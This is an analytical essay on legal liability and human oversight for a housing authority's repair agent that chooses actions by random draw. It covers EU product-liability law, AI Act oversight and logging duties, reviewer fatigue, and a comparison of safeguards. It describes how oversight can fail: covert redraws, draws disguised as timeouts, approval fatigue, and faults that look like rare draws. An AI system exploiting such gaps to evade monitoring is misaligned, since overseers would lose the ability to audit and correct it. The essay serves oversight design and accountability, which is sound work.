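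The agent's rare closure of a report is a design defect, because every copy of the agent has the same 1.1% chance of closing one. It resembles a manufacturing defect in that it affects only a few customers, and nobody knows in advance which. But a bottle that explodes because of a manufacturing defect differs from its blueprint, while the agent was working exactly as designed. The tenant can also propose an alternative design, the same agent without the option to close reports.

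A true manufacturing defect could still occur. The supplier might have promised a beta of 20 but set one copy to 5 by mistake, or a faulty random-number generator might cause the system to close 3% of reports in one town.

Language models are harder to classify. Suppose a developer's specification forbids encouraging self-harm, but the model does it once in 10,000 samples. A claimant could call that output a departure from the intended design. The developer could reply that the product is the model, and that every copy is equally likely to produce that output. I think the developer is right about the category, so the claimant would have to show that the developer could reasonably have lowered the rate. This is much harder to show for a language model than for a list of three actions.

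Two American rulings from May 2025 support different answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued over a chatbot he had talked with at length before killing himself. A federal judge in Florida let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its messages. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

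In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including its warnings about errors. The judge also refused to treat releasing a system that sometimes makes false statements as negligence in itself, since OpenAI would then be liable however much care it took. That ruling would be little help to the housing authority, which could have stopped the closures in a minute, whereas OpenAI had no way to stop ChatGPT from making mistakes.

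### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the European Union's 1985 product-liability rules. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day covered by neither set of rules. The European Union corrected the error in May 2026.

Under the directive, software now counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer, as does an organisation that develops a product for its own use, such as a housing authority that builds its own agent. An authority that buys an agent is normally outside the directive, but it may become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. If a manager lowered beta from 20 to 5, the authority's liability might depend on whether the supplier's risk assessment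 had foreseen that setting.

The directive has one test for all defects, which is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. Several of its details bear on random actions:

- Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so the supplier can't escape by printing in the manual that 1 report in 89 will close at random.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. A planned 1.1% is not even unexpected.
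- Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That won't work for a probability that the agent calculates before every draw.
- A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. One tenant's victory could therefore help tenants of every authority that bought the same agent.

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. Here that would include the permitted actions, the values, the beta and the number drawn. The court must presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke mandatory safety rules, including any legal duty to keep logs. If the case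 is excessively difficult to prove, perhaps because the tenant would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the tenant only has to show that a defect is likely. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

The supplier can rebut each presumption, but doing so may be awkward. If the tenant argues that closing a genuine report was an obvious malfunction, the supplier's natural reply is that the agent was working as intended. By saying so, the supplier admits that it intended the agent to close such reports at random.

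The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, so a supplier that doesn't record its random numbers may not be breaking any rule yet. It would also have no record of them to disclose, and the tenant would then have to argue that proof was excessively difficult.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves, so an applicant who was denied a loan by a random draw would get no compensation under it.

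### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must too. Germany passed its law in October. Nicolas (2026) expects in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that only the first court judgments will show when a software error justifies compensation. Austria had only a ministry draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An earlier survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

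A tenant in a country that is late in adopting the directive can't simply rely on it against a private supplier, because directives normally bind private parties only through national law. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the tenant may have a claim against the state for the delay. Countries that adopt it on time may also end up with different rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that national drafts differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, disclosure, and damages for non-material harm such as pain and suffering.

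These rules help the tenant sue the supplier. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with a negligence claim against the authority. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the tenant has to prove the authority's fault and its effects under ordinary national law.

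*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who should be responsible for harm that a system causes during testing. The new product rules may not cover a system that its maker has neither sold nor put into service.

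### Can a draw take the machine out of the moral question?

In *Randomness*, an interview on the research site of the French telecoms company Orange, the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues that a self-driving car that can't avoid a fatal crash should choose at random whom to spare. He thinks no criterion, whether set by a referendum or a formula, would be ethically flawless. People would still die if the car chose at random, but nobody could regard it as having judged one life to be worth more than another, and good and evil would remain purely human concepts.

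Grinbaum's model is the biblical story of Joshua, who asks God which of his people has stolen forbidden goods. God refuses to be an informer and tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on Achan, who first protests, then confesses to protect people's trust in the procedure. The parallel is imperfect, because Achan was guilty and the people in front of the car are not.

Frédéric Serval, a data analyst at LEGO, objects in the same interview that a person always defines the function a machine optimises. Grinbaum agrees, but the point also applies to his lottery. Suppose the car must hit either one person or five. An average of three people die with even odds, about 1.7 with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of sparing the larger group, and one if the car always spares the larger group. Somebody has to choose one of these policies. The draw may stop people from treating the car as a moral agent, but it doesn't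 protect the engineers who set the odds, and a court would question them just as it would question the housing authority.

Grinbaum also says that the choice need only appear random to users. Accepting this would be dangerous in practice, because a manufacturer could then hide a biased rule behind apparent randomness. Sealed commitments and public seeds are meant to prevent this. His proposal is most attractive when there is no reason to prefer either outcome, since a fixed rule might then always sacrifice the same kind of person.

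Chance also affects how people judge those who set the odds. Philosophers call it moral luck when someone's blame depends on things outside their control. In Thomas Nagel's example, two drivers are equally careless, but only one hits a child who runs into the road, and that driver seems to have done something far worse.

Negligence law makes liability depend on this luck, because there is no claim without damage. For a large authority the luck mostly evens out, with between 8 and 15 illnesses in a typical year. An authority with only 100 such reports a year would see an average of one illness about every 89 years. It could run the same policy for decades without facing a claim, so the threat of being sued gives it little reason to remove closing a report from the options that can be selected at random. A regulator that examined the odds could require both authorities to remove that option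 before anyone fell ill.

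## Human oversight of actions chosen by chance

A regulator would check the odds only occasionally, but the authority can have its own officer supervise the agent every day. What that officer can know depends on whether they step in before or after the draw.

An officer who approves the policy in advance sees the permitted actions, the values, beta and the resulting odds. The officer can work out from these that about 1,127 tenants a year will get no visit, and ask what justifies that. But the officer can't know who those tenants will be, or that one of them has a new baby the agent failed to notice.

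An officer who approves actions after the draw knows the tenant and the result but learns very little about the policy. A booked visit looks equally sensible whether the agent books one for 12% of such reports or for 37%, so the officer could approve hundreds of them without noticing that somebody had changed beta.

The authority could also show an officer the odds for each report just before the agent draws. The officer could then correct a wrong value without knowing how the draw would turn out. This officer would know much of what the other two officers know, but would have to read roughly 274 reports of this type every day.

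Approving a randomized policy and approving the individual actions it selects are not substitutes for each other. If a manager approves a policy with a 1.1% chance of closing a tenant's case, and an officer then cancels every closure as a mistake, the two disagree about the policy. They should resolve this by changing the policy, because otherwise whether the tenant gets a visit depends on whether the officer is at work.

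### A fault or a rare draw

Suppose the officer sees that the agent has closed a report about a broken boiler. The agent may have malfunctioned, or this may be one of the closures that the policy produces by design. The officer can't tell which is more likely without the propensity, which is the probability that the policy gave to closing the report.

Suppose a broken link to the service records closes one report in 1,000, regardless of the odds in the draw. In a year of 100,000 reports at beta 5, the fault causes about 100 closures and the draw about 1,126, so there is only an 8% chance that the fault caused a given closure. At beta 20 the draw almost never closes a report, so when one is closed, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that the fault caused it. The officer should call the engineers only in the second case, although the screen shows the same action in both.

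A fault can produce a reassuring propensity. If an error raises the value of closing from 0.2 to 1.1, the agent records a propensity of 50.6%, and the closure looks ordinary. The officer therefore also needs to know the usual propensity for this kind of report.

The officer can also check daily totals. At beta 5, the officer should expect about three closures a day. Ten or more in one day would happen by chance only about once every two years, so ten is a sensible threshold for investigating.

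### When the supervisor draws again

An officer who rejects an action has to decide what happens next, and the easiest option is often to press a button that makes the agent try again. Each way of using that button creates a different policy.

| What the officer does | Engineer today | Booked visit | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every result | 61.5% | 37.3% | 1.1% |
| Rejects closures and draws again until something else comes up | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% |
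| Draws again once whenever the result isn't an engineer | 85.2% | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Replaces each closure with an engineer, without a new draw | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0% |

Rejecting every closure gives exactly the same odds as removing closure from the agent's list of options. The authority could edit that list once instead of having the officer reject 1,127 closures a year by hand.

The officer who hopes for an engineer has far more influence. The first draw sends an engineer 61.5% of the time, and a second draw for the remaining 38.5% sends one at the same rate, which adds 23.7 percentage points. Nearly a quarter of all tenants with this report get an engineer because the officer rejected the first result. With unlimited redraws, every tenant would get one, and the draw would only delay the decision.

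No single value of beta describes this combined policy. Its odds of choosing an engineer over a booked visit match a beta of about 17.8, while its odds of choosing an engineer over a closure match one of about 6.6. An authority that still published "beta 5" would be misinforming its tenants, even if the officer meant well.

The officer has made part of the decision, so the record has to show that part too. It should contain the first action and its propensity, the number drawn, who rejected the action and why, every later draw, and the final action. If the officer follows a fixed rule, an auditor can then calculate that the true propensity of an engineer is 85.2%. If the officer redraws on a hunch, nobody can calculate the true propensity, and the weights that auditors use to test other policies will be wrong, as they are after covert redraws by an operator.

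*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar case for AI systems in general. Ordinary logs record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from how people delegate work to the system, supervise it and repair its mistakes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from the non-profit OWASP that requires logs of certain critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time and the outcome. Such a log would show who approved the action, but the authority would still have to add the rejected draws.

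An officer who wants to send an engineer should usually override the random draw and send one, rather than draw again. An override is clearly a human decision that someone must answer for, whereas a redraw makes the officer's preference look like chance.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it is uncertain whether the repair agent is one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk systems, including those that rank applications for social housing and those that allocate limited home-care hours, but heating repairs are not among them. Allocating engineers resembles allocating care hours, but a landlord owes its tenants repairs, so a repair may not be a public benefit. What follows assumes that the agent is high-risk.

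The oversight and logging duties don't apply yet, because the regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk rules also covers them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties start in December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the rules on regulated products. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' existing systems also applies to these duties.

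The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what supervisors must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies and unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to override an output "in any particular situation" and stop the system safely.

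Approving the policy in advance isn't enough to meet these requirements, because the officer must also be able to reverse an individual closure. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Stopping the repair agent safely takes some planning. If it just halts, no engineers go out, which is worse for tenants than the 1.1% chance of closure. A safe fallback might be to book a visit for every report until an officer can read it.

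When an agent acts by chance, automation bias may lead an officer who doesn't know about the draw to assume that the agent had a reason to close the report, and to search the tenant's message for one. The screen should therefore state that the agent rated closing the report as the worst option and chose it in a random draw, where it had a 1.1% chance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, who must enable awareness of the bias, and not adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes.

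The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. So if the authority had reason to think the closures might present such a risk, it would have to suspend the agent even though the closures were part of the design.

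### Whether the log must include seeds or probabilities

The EU AI Act's rule on logs, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, describes the events to record by their purpose. It lists specific contents, such as the times of use and the people who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention seeds, random numbers or probabilities.

The case for keeping probabilities is stronger under the oversight duty. An officer who can't tell a fault from a rare draw can hardly interpret a closure correctly or recognise an anomaly. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight if it lacks what the supervisor needs for the decision in question. This is an argument about what the law implies, and no court has tested it, because the duties don't yet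 apply.

The Act gives weaker support for recording seeds, because a supervisor can monitor the agent and reverse a closure without a seed. The seed matters when an ombudsman wants to replay the draw or prove that nobody chose the number, and it is unclear whether the Act's general aim of traceability extends that far.

The policy's settings probably belong in a different file, the technical documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's introductory recitals, under which this documentation should describe a system's algorithms, capabilities and limits. The list of actions and the value of beta fit that description. Anyone with these settings and the three logged values could recompute the odds of a particular closure, but couldn't recover the number drawn.

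Technical standards might supply the missing detail, but Mahale points out that the Commission asked the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12, which is itself worded generally. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international logging standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing hazards or helping the user monitor the system. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment until October 7, 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

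VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an engineering association's summary of earlier drafts, lists interventions by supervisors among the events that trigger logging, and retries after errors among the things to log. An officer's redraw would probably count as an intervention. If a supplier disguised unwanted draws as timeouts, the log would show the retries but not the results of the discarded draws. The summary doesn't mention seeds or probabilities.

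Even a complete log may be deleted before a tenant needs it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes the provider's duty to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The housing authority has the same duty for logs it controls. If it kept them for only six months, the record of the draw might be gone by the time a tenant who fell ill in January found a lawyer in August. A housing authority should keep these records for as long as tenants can sue.

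### Tired reviewers who disagree

Even a supervisor who can see every number can read only so many reports. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people can't approve each action of an agent carrying out long tasks. Its companion report recommends that people make decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use another AI to help. As the agent proves reliable, the organisation can relax its approval requirements.

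Proving that an agent is reliable takes longer when it acts by chance. If the authority stopped reviewing actions after 100 reports without a closure, an agent at beta 5 would pass about 32% of the time. The authority should check the agent's probability of choosing a closure, as well as its record, before relaxing the review.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a Singaporean framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Closing a report is high-stakes for a tenant with no heating. But a monitor that detects outliers by comparing the agent with its own past behaviour might not flag the closure, because the agent closes three such reports every day.

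Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of approval requests, since users who see many of them begin to approve them without reading. Anthropic's data on deployed agents are a little more encouraging, because experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they also approve actions automatically more often.

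In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a simple model of a reviewer checking 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were sent.

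Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows only that more review can be less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way. The failure rates are also high partly because the set of actions was deliberately difficult.

The same model gives a rough estimate for the housing authority. If an officer can read 50 reports a day with full attention but has to approve all 274, the officer would catch about 40% of the closures, and about 670 tenants a year would still get no visit. If a cold snap tripled the number of reports, the officer would catch only 27%, when closures do the most harm. An officer who saw only the closures would read about three a day and wouldn't tire.

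Reviewers also apply different standards. Turan had three language-model personas label the 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real officers might agree more or less. But if one officer redraws only closures and another redraws once for anything short of an engineer, a tenant's chance of a same-day visit depends on who is on shift. Without anyone having approved those odds, the chance would be 62.2% with the first officer and 85.2% with the second.

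### Comparing the safeguards

The authority can also change the system so that the officer has less to catch. The table shows the effects of five safeguards on the repair agent, starting from beta 5. The last column shows how often the agent would close the report if closing were mistakenly valued at 1.1.

| Safeguard | Engineer today | Booked visit | Closed | Closed, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
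| None | 61.5% | 37.3% | 1.1% | 50.6% |
| Bar actions valued below 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% | 50.6% |
| Raise beta to 20 when the stakes are high | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 1 in 10 million | 86.7% |
| Draw only among actions within 0.05 of the best | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Send near-ties, within 0.15 of the best, to a person | officer decides | officer decides | officer decides | officer decides |
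| Fix the result, then let an officer replace closures with an engineer | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0% | 50.6% before the officer acts |

**Barring low-valued actions** is easy to implement and keeps the random choice between the two kinds of visit. It also lets the agent close a report when that is the best action, such as when the tenant has sent the same message twice. However, the authority gives up its evidence about boilers that restart by themselves. The safeguard also depends on the values being right, so it doesn't help if an error raises the value of closing a report above the threshold.

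**Raising beta with the stakes** protects the people who would suffer most. If 5% of these reports come from households with a baby or a sick person, a beta of 20 for that group prevents about 56 closures a year but requires about 1,300 more same-day visits. The agent also learns less about those households. It can apply the higher beta only to households it recognises, so a tenant who doesn't mention the baby stays at beta 5. The safeguard is dangerous when the values are wrong. With the error, it raises the chance of closure from 50.6% to 86.7% for the tenants it should protect.

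**Using chance only among near-equal options** means that, by the agent's own estimates, no tenant loses much. It also limits chance to cases in which the authority has little reason to prefer one action. The authority has to choose the margin, and the result depends heavily on it. With a margin of 0.05, every tenant gets an engineer. With a margin of 0.15, the booked visit becomes an option again, and 37.8% of tenants get it at the usual softmax odds. With the narrower margin, the agent also closes every report when the error occurs, because no other option is then nearly equal to closing.

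**Sending near-ties to a person** gives the tenant a decision with reasons. It would also send all 274 daily reports to an officer, since the two visits are only 0.1 apart. If the officer always chose the engineer, each review would gain 0.037 on average by the agent's values, compared with 0.8 for each review of a closure, so the officer's time is worth about 21 times as much on closures. This safeguard catches the error in the table only because the mistaken value for closing, 1.1, happens to be close to the engineer's 1.0. An error that valued closing at 1.2 would not create a near-tie and so would not be reviewed.

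**Fixing the result before a person sees it** protects the draw. If the random number comes from a key fixed for the day, as at Felten's checkpoint, an officer who presses "try again" gets the same answer and can change it only by openly overriding it. The propensity of the original draw remains correct, and the record shows separately what the officer did. On its own this prevents no closures, but it makes the error conspicuous, because the officer would see about 139 closures a day instead of three.

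The authority could combine several of these. The agent would never close a report by random draw. Whenever closing had the highest value, it would pass the report to an officer, who could check whether the tenant had sent a duplicate. For other reports, it would draw between the two visits, with the result fixed in advance, and use a higher beta for vulnerable households. The officer would see only suspected duplicates in normal weeks, but would receive all 274 reports on the first day of the scoring error.
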